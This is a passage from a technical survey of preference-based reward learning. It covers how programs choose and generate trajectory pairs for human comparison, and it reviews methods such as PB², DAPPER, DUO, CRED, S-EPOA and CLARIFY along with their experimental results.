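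The same analysis gives a way to choose the next pair. The program picks the pair with the largest value of √(Δφᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹Δφ), which is high for differences that earlier pairs covered poorly. After the speed-only pairs, with λ = 0.01, another pair at (2, 0) scores 1, while a pair at (0, 2) scores 20. A small difference in distance, (0, 0.2), scores 2. A second trajectory identical to the first scores 0. The rule needs no reward model, but it leaves out p(1 − p), so scaling up a difference always raises its score, even when the answer is obvious.

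Zhu and colleagues also examined rankings, which OpenAI split into pairs for InstructGPT. They proved that splitting a ranking into pairs still leads to the right weights, but that fitting the ranking as a whole gives a more precise estimate once there is enough data. Simulations with rankings of four and nine items agreed with the proof, and the advantage was larger with nine.

### Rewards that give the same answers

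In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) examine what remains unknown about a reward function even with unlimited data. They group reward functions that give the same probability to every answer. Comparisons can identify the right group but can't show which of its members is the true reward function, so the reward is only partially identifiable. This is harmless if every member of the group leads to the same behaviour.

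Potential shaping is one source of ambiguity. It assigns an arbitrary number Φ(s) to each state s and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is now the discount factor. Over a complete trajectory, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state. The returns of two trajectories from the same start therefore change by the same amount, which leaves the difference between them unchanged.

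For example, suppose the robot can start from either of two depots, and the customer values trips from the north depot 5 points more. If both trips in every query start from the same depot, the 5 points always cancel, so the program can learn the best route from each depot but not which depot to use. To learn that, it would need queries that compare trips from different depots.

Short clips can reveal more about a reward function than complete trajectories. Suppose a reward function gives a robot 3 points for entering a bridge and takes them away when it leaves. Complete trips have the same total with or without this rule, but a clip that starts off the bridge and ends on it scores 3 points more with the rule. Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of clips determine the reward for every possible transition. The proof needs comparisons between clips of different lengths, including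 between a single step and an empty clip.

Many systems compare only clips of equal length, which reintroduces an ambiguity. Knox and colleagues point out that when clips are scored by their summed reward, adding a constant to every step raises both totals equally. Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. Adding two points per step leaves the probability of every answer unchanged, but the robot now gains one point per step and gets the most reward by never reaching the goal. Knox and colleagues saw this problem in their experiments. Comparing a two-step clip with a four-step clip would reveal the added constant, because it changes the difference between the totals by four points.

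The rewards for transitions that the agent cannot reach also remain unknown. If roadworks close a footbridge while the customer is answering queries, the program learns nothing about the reward for crossing it, and any value it uses after the bridge reopens will be a guess.

A person who never makes mistakes can reveal less than one who sometimes does. Knox and colleagues give an example in which an agent can either take a safe zero points or gamble, with equal chances of winning some amount and losing 10. The gamble is worthwhile only if the win is worth more than 10. A perfectly consistent person prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss whether the win is worth 9 or 11, so their answers reveal the order of the outcomes but not the distances between them.

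Under the Bradley–Terry model, those distances can be inferred from how often the person makes mistakes. The person would choose the safe result over the win about once in 8,100 queries if the win is worth 9, and about once in 60,000 if it is worth 11. No one would collect that many answers, and a few misclicks would hide the difference. Comparing the win with an outcome already known to be worth 10 would work better, because the person would pick the win 27% of the time if it is worth 9 and 73% if it is worth 11. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results for noisy comparisons depend heavily on the exact form of the noise.

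### Choosing pairs when the model is wrong

If the model of the person is right, a program can choose pairs by their content without distorting the fit. The probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of each answer and each pair's selection. If the selection depends only on the trajectories and earlier answers, its probability is the same for every w and drops out of the fit. Choosing pairs by information gain meets this condition, as does redrawing the second trajectory until it differs from the first. A filter that depends on the answer itself can distort the fit. If the program discarded queries in which the customer picked the high street, the customer would seem fonder of quiet streets than they are.

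Skalse and colleagues left the case of a wrong model to future work, but a small calculation shows why the choice of pairs matters in that case. Suppose the customer values the first 200 metres of quiet street at one point per 100 metres and does not care about any beyond that. The program still assumes r = w·x, with x in hundreds of metres. The table shows the value of w that the program would learn from unlimited answers.

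| Quiet streets on the two trips | Quieter trip chosen | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m and none | 88% | 1.0 |
| 400 m and 200 m | 50% | 0 |
| 400 m and none | 88% | 0.5 |
| The first two kinds, equally often | 69% | 0.4 |

One customer's answers produce four different weights because the fit uses the weight whose predictions are closest on average over the pairs the program showed. If a detour loses 0.7 points for every 100 metres of quiet street it adds, a robot with a weight of 1.0 will always take it, and a robot with any of the other three never will. The customer would want the detour only for the first 200 metres.

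Removing exact duplicates is safe even here, because they didn't affect the fit. Replacing them with new pairs changes the mix of pairs, which can change the fitted weight. Choosing pairs by information gain doesn't prevent this, because the program calculates the gain from the same wrong model. It helps to show pairs that resemble the choices the robot will face, and to check the fitted weight on a different kind of pair.

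### Partial return against regret

Systems that learn from human preferences may usually rely on a wrong model of the person. Most assume that people compare clips by partial return, the sum of the rewards within each clip. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) notes that many researchers fit this model to real human answers even though regret describes those answers better.

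When actions have predictable results, Knox and colleagues define a clip's regret as

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the most reward that the agent could still collect from a state. The two clips in their example, which lose one point per step for two steps, tie under partial return. Suppose both start ten steps from the goal, one ends eight steps away and the other twelve. The first clip has a regret of −10 − (−2 − 8) = 0 and the second has −10 − (−2 − 12) = 4, so the regret model predicts that people will choose the first 98% of the time.

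If the program has to learn the penalty for each step, this pair is a duplicate under partial return, because both clips contain two steps. Under regret, the clips differ by four times that penalty, so the answer is informative.

Conversely, two clips of the same gamble, one won and one lost, have very different partial returns but equal regret, because the agent made the same decision in both.

The two models predict the same preference when both trajectories start in the same state, run until the task ends, and involve no chance. Someone who builds such pairs therefore doesn't need to know which model people follow. But complete trips take longer to watch, and pairs that share a starting state cannot reveal which depot the customer prefers.

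To test whether the regret or partial return model fits people better, Knox and colleagues recruited workers online and taught them a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a point or two for ordinary moves. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 answers from 50 people. The average prediction loss was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing, which means they gave people's actual answers a typical probability of about 57%, 54% and 50%. Regret did better, but neither model predicted individual answers well.

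Both models led to near-optimal policies when the program learned from about 180 answers or more. With between 18 and 90 answers, regret led to them more often. The choice of pairs favored partial return, because the researchers had collected a second batch solely to help it. Without that batch, which regret did not need, the policies learned with partial return did worse than acting at random.

### Asking people to judge differently

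In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to change how people answer instead of changing the model to fit people. They used a similar delivery game and told people the reward for each kind of move. They measured whether each intervention made people's answers fit the intended model better than a control group's.

| Intervention | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
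|---|---|---|---|
| Display each clip's partial return or regret | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Train people to calculate it | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Train them, then switch to a new game | 10 | Yes | No |
| Change only the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |

The first intervention is only a test of principle, since a program would already need the reward to display these figures. In the last intervention, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered either "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

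The training towards regret may have failed to carry over because it was tiring. Participants in that group reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to calculate partial return. They also had less room to improve, because the untrained control group already fitted regret better than the trained group fitted partial return.

Closer agreement with a preference model did not always produce a better reward. In the first training experiment, people trained to use partial return followed it more closely than the control group did, but the program learned worse rewards from their answers. Training people to follow a model cannot add information the model leaves out, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to the ambiguities of partial return.

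Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the vehicle to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to get people to judge where the vehicle ended up, luck included. The answers did not move significantly towards that standard, but they did move towards regret. Each group had ten people, so the result only justifies testing the wording before collecting many labels.

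### Comparing an option with itself

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options of unknown value. In a dueling bandit, the learner picks two options each time and finds out only which one won. The usual aim is to keep the total shortfall relative to the best option small, which means trying options that are close to the best.

This aim leads to duplicate pairs. If the canal trip is worth 3 points and the high street 1, comparing them gives an average shortfall of 1 point per trip relative to always using the canal. Comparing the canal with itself gives no shortfall but also no information, so a learner that minimises the shortfall will choose this comparison more and more often. That makes sense if the customer has to take every trip, but it wastes the time of someone hired only to give answers. In the second case, the goal should be only to make a good final choice,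 which is known as best-policy identification.

Thompson sampling doesn't avoid duplicates by itself. If the learner is 90% sure that the canal is best, draws two plausible rewards independently, and takes the best trip under each, the two trips will match 82% of the time. Two plain rollouts from a 90/10 policy match at the same rate. Top-two sampling redraws the second reward until a different option is best, much as double Thompson sampling does for language models.

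Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, extend the approach to trajectories with Posterior Sampling for Preference Learning (PSPL). The program starts from a set of old comparisons, which may come from a rater with limited knowledge of the true reward. It uses them to form beliefs about the reward and about how actions change the state. In each round, it

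1. draws two plausible rewards and two plausible models of the environment,
2. computes the best policy for each combination of reward and model,
3. runs both policies and asks the rater which trajectory is better,
4. updates its beliefs from the answer and from what happened in the two runs.

After the last round, it returns the best policy for the most probable reward and environment.

Although top-two sampling inspired PSPL, the method has no step that rejects a repeated policy or trajectory. When the two trajectories are identical, the rater's answer adds no information about the reward. PSPL can still learn how the environment behaves from the trajectories, but it could do that without asking a rater.

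Agnihotri and colleagues prove a limit on how far the final policy falls short of the best one. Let K be the number of new comparisons, S the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in a run. With probability at least 1 − 3δ₁, the expected shortfall is at most

√{[10δ₂S²AH³·ln(2KSA/δ₁) + 3SAH²ε²] ÷ [2K(1 + ln(SAH/δ₁)) − ln(SAH/δ₁)]}.

The bound depends on the old data through δ₂, which limits the chance that a policy based on that data alone falls short by more than ε. Better old data therefore lowers the bound, and new comparisons lower it roughly in proportion to 1/√K.

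The bound covers the algorithm as written, duplicates included, but it is loose. In a small problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps, each step earns at most one point, so no policy can fall short of the best by more than 5. With δ₁ = 0.1, δ₂ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the bound drops below 5 only after about 4,600 comparisons. It shows that PSPL eventually finds a good policy, but gives little idea of how many answers a person would have to provide, or how many of them a rule against duplicates would save.

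## Producing two different behaviours to compare, from 2022 onward

A selection rule doesn't help if all the candidates are alike. Suppose the delivery robot now takes the high street 99% of the time. If the program records ten trips, there is a 90% chance that all ten follow the high street. Every pair then shows the same route twice, so even the highest-ranked pair is useless. Recording more trips helps only slowly, because even with 100 trips there is a 37% chance that none takes the canal.

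Ordinary training tends to create this situation. Each new policy usually starts as a copy of the last one and changes a little, so successive policies behave alike even after the reward model has changed. *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025) calls this policy bias. Many robot policies are also deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in the same state. *EnQuery* (de Heuvel, Seiler and Bennewitz, 2024) points out that such a policy produces the same trajectory every time it runs with the same start, goal and set of obstacles.

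The second trajectory then has to come from another source. Researchers have used plans the robot considered and rejected, a different policy, a different guess at what the person wants, and altered surroundings.

### Trajectories a planner rejected

A planner examines many possible trajectories before the robot moves, so the rejected ones are available with almost no extra computation. Liu and colleagues use them as candidates for queries. Their robot first learns a dynamics model, a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. It then plans in rounds, using the cross-entropy method. In each round, the program draws a batch of action sequences from a bell-shaped distribution, scores the predicted trajectories with the reward model plus a bonus for unfamiliar states, and fits the next distribution to the highest scorers. After the last round, the robot takes the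 first action of the average sequence and plans again.

The batches quickly become less varied. If the score rose steadily with a single number and the program kept the top 10% each time, the standard deviation of that number would fall to 41% of its previous value each round, and to about 1% of its original value after five rounds. The program therefore saves trajectories from all the rounds at one random moment in each run, taking high scorers from the last round and lower scorers from earlier ones. An ensemble of reward models estimates the information gain of each pair, and the program asks about the pairs with the highest estimates. Liu and colleagues add that the late-round trajectories show what the current reward model favours, so the person can correct a bad reward early.

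The person judges these trajectories before the robot carries out any of them, which is safer than trying bad behaviour on a real machine. However, an error in the dynamics model could lead the person to judge a movement the robot cannot make.

Liu and colleagues tested the method with a simulated teacher that made no mistakes and skipped pairs with nearly equal rewards. In a task where a robot arm scratches an itch, the method scored −26.9 after eight training runs, while PEBBLE scored −46.1 after 100, both with 80 queries. But the eight runs don't include the 2,500 used to learn the dynamics model, whereas PEBBLE used 150 runs for exploration. The extra runs make more sense if many people will teach the same robot, because the dynamics model does not depend on anyone's preferences. No experiment used only the last round's trajectories, so we don't know how much the earlier rounds contribute.

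### Four policies for the same trip

EnQuery trains four policies for a robot that has to drive past a person to reach a goal. All four begin as copies of one trained policy. During further training, the loss for policy i includes an extra term proportional to

−κ·(d/8 + 1/4)·Σ(aᵢ − aⱼ)²,

where aᵢ is the speed and turning rate that policy i chooses in a given state, the sum runs over the other policies j, d is the distance to the goal in metres, and κ sets the strength of the term. Training reduces the loss, so it pushes the policies' actions apart. The push is four times as strong six metres from the goal as at the goal itself, which helps all four policies arrive.

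Some policies satisfied this term by driving in loops. The researchers added a penalty for a robot that crosses its own path and removed any trajectory with a loop or a collision from the queries.

To build a query, the program runs all four policies in the same scene and picks two of the trips at random. The trips share a start, a goal and a set of obstacles, so any difference between them comes from the policies. However, the formula compares actions, while the person judging the trips sees only routes, and two policies can steer differently at every moment and still pass an obstacle on the same side. In the published examples, some policies passed obstacles on opposite sides, but when the way to the goal was clear, one usually drove straight there and the others meandered.

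A simulated teacher supplied all the labels, always preferring the trip with the greater minimum distance from the person. The researchers compared EnQuery with four-second clips of a single policy driving through random scenes. The original policy's minimum distance from the person averaged 1.2 metres. The table gives this average after further training on the learned reward.

| Queries | Closest distance with EnQuery | Closest distance with single-policy clips |
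|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.2 m | 2.5 m |
| 60 | 2.1 m | 2.7 m |

The reward models showed a similar reversal. EnQuery's model predicted held-out answers better with fewer than 18 queries and worse with 18 or more, possibly because four fixed policies soon stop producing new behaviour, while random scenes continue to produce it. Some of EnQuery's early advantage may also come from showing whole trips, which contain more behaviour than four-second clips.

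### Three policies that keep learning

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB²*, keep training their policies as the answers arrive. They use three policies and one reward model. The reference policy simply maximises the learned reward. The other two also earn a bonus for reaching states that reveal which policy is acting. To calculate it, a network called a discriminator looks at a state and guesses which of the three policies reached it. If it gives the correct policy a probability of q, the bonus before rescaling is

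log q − log(1/3).

A guess at chance level earns nothing, and a certain one earns 1.1.

A policy receives the bonus only while its return under the learned reward is at least about 90% of the reference policy's. This limits how far the bonus can push a policy toward behaviour that is distinctive but bad. After each batch of answers, the program copies the reference policy into the other two and switches off the bonus for 5,000 steps, so that all three first adapt to the new reward model. The queries use recent segments from all three policies.

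A maze experiment shows how this can help. After four answers, the reward model wrongly gave higher scores to the upper-left part of the maze, both in PB² and in QPA, Hu and colleagues' method of asking about one policy's recent behaviour. QPA's agent was still stuck there after 20 answers. In PB², one of the three policies had found a better path by the twelfth query. Comparisons with the other two policies trained the reward model to score this path higher, and by the sixteenth query all three were heading the right way. QPA's own tests could not rule out this kind of failure.

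A simulated teacher provided all the labels. It answered correctly unless the true returns of two segments were within a set percentage of each other, in which case it chose at random. With that percentage at zero, PB² and QPA performed about equally well. At 10%, PB² scored about 750 on two-legged walking, compared with 400 for QPA and 350 for PEBBLE. This result is consistent with PB² producing fewer close pairs, but Driss and colleagues do not report how many each method produced.

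The results with very few queries are mixed. In an open square where the agent had to reach the opposite corner, PB² scored −211 and QPA −406 after four queries, but QPA was slightly ahead after ten (−112 against −127). In the maze, PB² had the lowest score of four methods after eight queries and the highest after 20. Each score is an average of five runs, and the spread between runs was often as large as the difference between methods.

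### Retraining from scratch

Copying a trained policy saves time, but the copy starts with the old policy's behaviour. Kadokawa and colleagues avoid this by training a new policy from scratch every time they update the reward model. They keep all the old policies, and each query compares a trajectory from the newest policy with one from an earlier policy.

Their program learns what counts as a useful difference from the answers. The person may reply "can't decide", and a network D uses these replies to predict whether a pair will get a definite answer. The reward for training each new policy is

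r = 0.4·R_H + 0.6·R_D,

where R_H is the learned preference reward. R_D is the predicted chance that the person could choose between the new policy's behaviour and an earlier policy's, averaged over all the earlier policies. A policy therefore earns reward both for behaving well and for being easy to rank against its predecessors.

Two ways of walking can look very different and still be hard to rank, because both may be equally far from what the person wants. DAPPER tries to avoid such pairs, and it leaves out undecided answers when it fits the reward model, which discards the information in those ties.

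Most of the experiments used a simulated annotator. It preferred the walk closer to a target posture and replied "can't decide" when the difference between the two walks' errors fell below a threshold. To find realistic thresholds, the researchers asked five people to compare 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot walking with different body heights and tilts. They could not decide on about 60% of the closest pairs, but they always decided when the errors differed by more than 0.4. The researchers then ran their main tests at thresholds of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

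With the threshold at 0.4, DAPPER learned the target posture within 2,000 queries, while the methods that took both trajectories from one policy did not. A version of DAPPER without R_D needed more than three times as many queries as the full method. Fewer undecided answers explain only part of DAPPER's advantage, because the basic single-policy method still did worse when the researchers set the threshold to zero, so that the annotator answered every query. Kadokawa and colleagues attribute this to policy bias, which kept that method from trying substantially different behaviour.

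The DAPPER experiments also used GPT-5 as the annotator, giving it three frames from each video. A statistical test converted its uncertain judgements to "can't decide". With pairs from a single policy, 47% of the queries ended undecided, and 62% of the remaining labels were correct. With DAPPER's pairs, those figures were 24% and 85%. People may respond differently.

### Variety across a batch of questions

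A batch of questions can be repetitive even if the two trajectories in each pair differ. *DUO*, by Feng, Jiang and colleagues, deals with this by filtering the agent's record in three stages. The program

1. samples trajectories that the current policy would be likely to produce, including suitable ones from older policies, and pairs random segments from them,
2. removes pairs for which all the reward models favour the same segment, and ranks the rest by the gap between the highest and lowest predicted probability,
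3. groups the top pairs by the predicted difference in reward at each time step, and asks about one pair from each group.

In the earlier example with three reward models, the gap is 0 for the identical trips, 0.03 for the nearly identical trips and 0.80 for the trips on which the models disagree, so a duplicate ranks last.

The third stage groups pairs by reward because trajectories that look different often have similar values. Feng and colleagues warn that a program that looks for variety in appearance could use its questions on many kinds of bad behaviour.

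The first stage can reduce the variety within pairs. It adds up the log-probabilities that the current policy gives to a trajectory's actions and never samples a trajectory whose total is below average. Suppose the delivery robot's record contains 50 trips by each route, and the current policy takes the high street 90% of the time. A high-street trip scores log 0.9, or −0.11, and a canal trip scores log 0.1, or −2.30. The average is −1.20, so the program samples only high-street trips. If it compared whole trips, both trips in every pair would take the same route, whereas two plain rollouts would take different routes 18% of the time.

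Exact repeats are unlikely in Feng and colleagues' experiments, because the robots move continuously and the program compares short segments from random moments. Still, the example shows that favouring the current policy's behaviour can reduce variety.

With a scripted teacher, DUO did better than five other methods on most of seven tasks. Removing any of its three stages made it worse. Some of its advantage came from timing, because DUO dropped redundant pairs and so asked fewer questions at once and kept asking for longer. With a similarly long schedule on four-legged walking, the other methods all improved, but DUO stayed ahead.

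In the one test with a human teacher, a person already familiar with the task answered 150 queries each for DUO and PEBBLE to teach a four-legged robot to stand and wave its right hind leg. The robot trained with DUO succeeded in all ten trials, while the one trained with PEBBLE hardly stood up. The difference is large, but it comes from one person teaching one behaviour.

### One trajectory for each supposed reward

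A program can also get different trajectories by supposing that the person wants different things. Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*, start from a probability distribution over feature weights, as Bıyık and colleagues did. For each query, the program

1. draws many lists of weights from its current beliefs,
2. keeps a smaller number that point in dissimilar directions, as measured by cosine similarity,
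3. computes the best trajectory for each list it has kept,
4. calculates the information gain of every pair and asks about the highest-scoring one.

Ten lists give 45 pairs to score. Each trajectory is the best way to do the task for someone with those preferences, so the person compares two sensible plans.

CRED has two protections against the duplicates that the method of Katz, Le Bihan and Kochenderfer could produce. Weights of 1 and 5 on quiet streets point in the same direction, so the second step treats them as alike. If two dissimilar lists of weights still lead to the same trip, the pair has no information gain, and the fourth step chooses a better pair if there is one.

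There may be no better pair to compare. Suppose the canal is both quieter and faster than the high street. A customer who wants quiet and one who wants speed would both choose the canal, so the two supposed rewards produce the same route. With only these routes, the robot has no good way to learn how many extra minutes quiet is worth.

### Changing the surroundings

CRED can deal with this by changing the simulated environment. For example, it could close a canal bridge so that the quiet route takes ten minutes longer. The two customers would then choose different routes, and an answer would show whether quiet or speed matters more.

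The program looks for useful changes with Bayesian optimisation, a search method suited to problems where each trial takes a lot of computation. It tries one environment, carries out the four steps there, and records the information gain of the best pair. It then fits a statistical model to the results, which predicts the gain in untried environments and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The next environment it tries is the one with the highest sum of predicted gain and a multiple of the uncertainty. When the search ends, the person sees the best pair from all the environments tried.

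Tung and colleagues tested this with ten simulated users, each with different weights, on a lunar lander with adjustable wind, a robot arm carrying coffee over a table with movable objects, and a delivery robot on streets whose surfaces could change. The correlation between the learned and true rewards reached 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the streets. A baseline method took its trajectories from a policy trained on the average of the current beliefs, with some random exploration. Its correlation levelled off at around 0.6, and it produced no informative queries after about eight rounds.

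The researchers then asked 25 people to answer six queries per task. They told the participants which behaviour to prefer, such as avoiding electronics on the table or asphalt on the streets, so they could check the learned reward against a known one. The results in the table are medians.

| Measure | CRED | Random trajectories in random environments | One policy with exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
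| Correlation with the stated reward, table | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Correlation with the stated reward, streets | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.38 |
| Ease of choosing, from 1 to 7 | 6.0 | 4.5 | 5.0 |

On the table task, the correlations for CRED and for the random trajectories did not differ significantly. Participants reported less mental effort with CRED than with either alternative.

The method of altering the surroundings assumes that a person's weights are the same in an imagined environment as in the real one. This study could not test that assumption because the participants followed instructions. A customer who accepts a ten-minute delay in a simulation may be less patient when waiting for dinner.

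### How much variety helps

Several of these studies varied how strongly they encouraged behaviours to differ, or how many policies they used. Simulated teachers provided the labels in all the tests below except EnQuery's, which measured driving and needed no labels.

| Setting | Low values | Best or chosen value | High values |
|---|---|---|---|
| de Heuvel and colleagues: strength κ | More similar actions | 0.0625 | Above 0.07, the share of trips that reach the goal falls quickly |
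| Driss and colleagues: weight of the bonus | At 0, lower return | 0.1 to 0.25 | At 1, lower return |
| Driss and colleagues: number of policies | With 2, lower final return | 3 or 4 | With 5, no clear benefit |
| Kadokawa and colleagues: share of R_D in the reward | At 0, more queries | 0.6 | Slower learning |

More variety therefore improves the queries only up to a point. Policies that earn too much of their reward for being different get worse at the task, and answers about their behaviour are less useful for improving a good policy. With five policies, ten queries per round may also be too few to cover them all. Kadokawa and colleagues also tried rewarding each new policy for the distance between its features and those of earlier policies. This gave the annotator enough pairs they could rank, but the program learned more slowly than when it used its predictions of which pairs would get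 an answer.

CRED's experiments are the clearest sign that tests with simulated users may overstate the value of highly varied pairs. In simulations of the street task, CRED beat every alternative that used random environments except the one that also used random trajectories. These trajectories did not have to reach the customer, so their features varied more. Real participants found them harder to judge, and the program learned a less accurate reward from their answers. A simulated user can add up the features of any trajectory exactly, however strange it looks.

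Very different trajectories also tend to differ in several features at once, so a single answer reveals only their combined effect. If the canal trip is quieter, slower and ends at the back door, a pair of trips that differ only in the door would directly test which door the customer prefers, provided the customer cares enough about it to answer reliably.

Some of the experiments also help to separate the benefit of producing different behaviour from the benefit of choosing pairs well. EnQuery and PB² choose at random among the trajectories their policies produce, so a selection rule cannot explain their results. DAPPER chooses the older policy in each pair with a probability proportional to exp(α·D). But D lies between 0 and 1 and α is set to 0.001, so according to the published formula no policy is more than about 0.1% more likely to be chosen than another. The choice is almost random,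 and the benefit must come mainly from how DAPPER trains its policies. Higher values of α gave more pairs that the annotator could rank, but made the queries less varied and slowed learning.

Tung and colleagues tested CRED without the supposed rewards and, separately, without the search over environments. Each time, learning was slower or the final reward was less accurate. They also replaced the search with the same number of randomly chosen environments, while still computing a trajectory for each supposed reward. This did worse than the full method in all three tasks, so the search's benefit did not come only from varying the environments.

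Producing different behaviour takes a lot of computation. CRED has to compute a new set of trajectories in every environment it tries, so ten supposed rewards in 20 environments would take 200 optimisations for a single question. PB² took 7 to 21 hours to train on the locomotion tasks, while the single-policy methods took between half an hour and two hours. Driss and colleagues estimate that PB² takes three to four times as long. That is about right for their navigation tasks, which took 20 minutes instead of five, but the factor appears to be ten or more for locomotion. They train the policies one after another and expect parallel training to reduce the difference.

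Extra computation per question can still save time overall if the program needs fewer questions. DAPPER reached its target in about half the time of the single-policy method, even after the researchers shortened that method's training between batches. They estimated that a person would need 70 seconds to answer each batch of ten questions. Training the next policy took another 12 to 13 minutes, so someone teaching the robot live would spend most of the session waiting.

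## Choosing pairs that people can tell apart, from 2024 onward

A program learns most from an answer it cannot predict, but the person may be just as unsure of that answer. If two trajectories have nearly equal scores, neither the reward model nor the person can easily rank them, and the program may collect a wrong label or none. Information gain accounts for this by subtracting the person's uncertainty. Most systems built on neural networks instead use ensemble disagreement, which does not account for it.

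### Why both are unsure about the same pairs

Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024), in *S-EPOA*, offer a proof that disagreement favours close pairs. Suppose each reward model estimates the total reward of each segment with an independent error of standard deviation c. If the true totals differ by Δ, the variance of the predicted preferences across the ensemble is approximately

μ(1 − μ)(1 − 1/t), where μ = σ(Δ/t) and t = √(1 + πc²/4).

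At c = 1, the variance is 0.063 for equal totals, 0.038 for a difference of 2 and 0.011 for a difference of 4. The logistic curve is steepest in the middle, so the same error in the scores changes the prediction most when the totals are close.

The proof's conclusion is too strong for duplicates, because it treats a model's errors on the two segments as unrelated. A network that overrates one canal trip will overrate a nearly identical one by almost the same amount, and the two errors cancel. If the errors have a correlation of 0.99, the variance for equal totals falls from 0.063 to about 0.001, and for identical segments it is zero. Selecting by disagreement therefore tends to avoid segments that are alike in every detail and to favour segments that differ in content but are about equally good, such as a limping walk and a crouching one. A person may see the difference clearly and still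 be unable to rank them. Entropy sampling ranks both kinds of pair highly.

Letting people decline a question prevents many of the resulting errors. Kadokawa and colleagues let five people answer "can't decide" about videos of a walking robot, and more than 80% of the definite answers were correct at every level of similarity. People still spend time watching the pairs they decline to judge, so several researchers have tried to choose pairs that people are more likely to answer.

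### Segments from different skills

In S-EPOA, the agent learns a range of skills before anyone gives feedback. One policy network produces all of them. It receives a list of ten numbers, z, along with the state, and different lists lead to different behaviour. A typical reward for learning skills is

log q(s | z) − log p(s),

where q is the estimated probability of reaching state s with skill z, and p is the probability of reaching it with any skill. The agent therefore earns most in states that one skill reaches often and the others seldom do.

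A second network, R(z), estimates the total learned reward of a trajectory that uses skill z. The program draws random pairs of segments from different skills and asks about the pair with the highest value of

(1 + |R(z₀) − R(z₁)|)·(1 + V),

where V is the ensemble disagreement. The program rescales the gap and V to lie between 0 and 1, so the score runs from 1 to 4. The widest possible gap with no disagreement scores 2, while a medium value of 0.5 on both scores 2.25.

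However, the gap measures the difference between skills, but the person sees only short segments. Suppose the delivery robot has a canal skill and a high-street skill, and both begin by leaving the depot through the same gate. Two clips of the robot leaving through the gate, one from each skill, would be a duplicate pair, but the pair could still score 2 because the skills differ.

Mu and colleagues tested S-EPOA with a simulated teacher that answered at random when the returns of the two whole trajectories differed by less than a fraction ε of the recent average. This arrangement suits S-EPOA, since R(z) estimates trajectory returns too. At ε = 0.3, the teacher could distinguish these shares of the pairs:

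| Task | Chosen by disagreement | Chosen by S-EPOA |
|---|---|---|
| Cheetah running | 33% | 48% |
| Two-legged running | 24% | 46% |
| Four-legged walking | 36% | 38% |
| Four-legged running | 25% | 29% |

Even with S-EPOA, more than half the answers were random. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so on two-legged running about 73% of S-EPOA's labels were correct, compared with 62% for pairs chosen by disagreement.

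S-EPOA outperformed four other methods, including PEBBLE, in most of the locomotion tests at ε = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. It also did well on three robot-arm tasks at ε = 0.2. The size of its lead is less certain because some scores varied widely. In one comparison at ε = 0.3, S-EPOA scored 444 after 500 queries (standard deviation 39), while SURF, a method that generates extra labels from confident predictions, scored 404 (standard deviation 116). After 10,000 queries, S-EPOA scored 569 (standard deviation 197) and SURF scored 468.

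Cleaner labels probably explain only part of S-EPOA's lead. S-EPOA spent 500,000 to a million steps learning skills, while PEBBLE spent 9,000 steps exploring before its first query. On four-legged running, learning skills first helped considerably under either selection rule, and choosing pairs by skill helped further. S-EPOA also learned faster than its rivals with a perfect teacher, for whom no pair is hard to judge.

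### Learning from skipped questions

An agent that has only a fixed set of recordings cannot practise new skills. For this case, *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the questions that people skip as a guide to which pairs are hard to tell apart. An encoder network turns each segment into 16 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point. Training moves the points for a skipped pair closer together and those for an answered pair further apart.

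A second rule uses the answers themselves. If the person preferred A to B in one query and C to D in another, training reduces

d(A, C) + d(B, D) − d(A, D) − d(C, B),

where d is the distance between two points. Winners thus gather near other winners, and losers near losers. Because the rule combines queries in twos, 100 answers give 4,950 combinations to train on, which helps prevent overfitting. In a task where a robot arm sweeps an object into a target area, the success rate was 40% with neither rule, 53% with the first alone, 62% with the second alone and 68% with both.

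To choose new questions, the program groups earlier pairs by distance and finds the share a that the teacher answered at each distance. It calculates max(0, 2a − 1) and a/(1 − a), rescales each to sum to one over all distances, and averages the two. It then multiplies the average by how common that distance is. The table shows the effect when three distances are equally common.

| Distance between segments | Share answered | Share of pairs before | Share of pairs after |
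|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30% | 33% | 2% |
| Medium | 60% | 33% | 17% |
| Large | 90% | 33% | 81% |

The expected share of answered questions rises from 60% to 84%. The program then picks the remaining pairs with the most disagreement. Identical segments have a distance of zero, so this step also removes most duplicates.

The simulated teacher in these experiments skipped a pair when the segments' true returns differed by less than a fraction ε of an average segment's return. Its answer rates support the claim about disagreement. Across four tasks at ε = 0.5, it answered 13% to 32% of the pairs from OPRL, Shin and colleagues' disagreement-based method for fixed recordings, compared with 36% to 50% for a plain reward model without that selection rule and 47% to 76% for CLARIFY.

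Mu and colleagues also varied the threshold. The table gives success rates for some of the robot-arm tasks, averaged over six runs with 1,000 queries each.

| Task | OPRL, ε = 0.5 | OPRL, ε = 0.7 | CLARIFY, ε = 0.5 | CLARIFY, ε = 0.7 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a dial | 57% | 63% | 78% | 79% | 77% |
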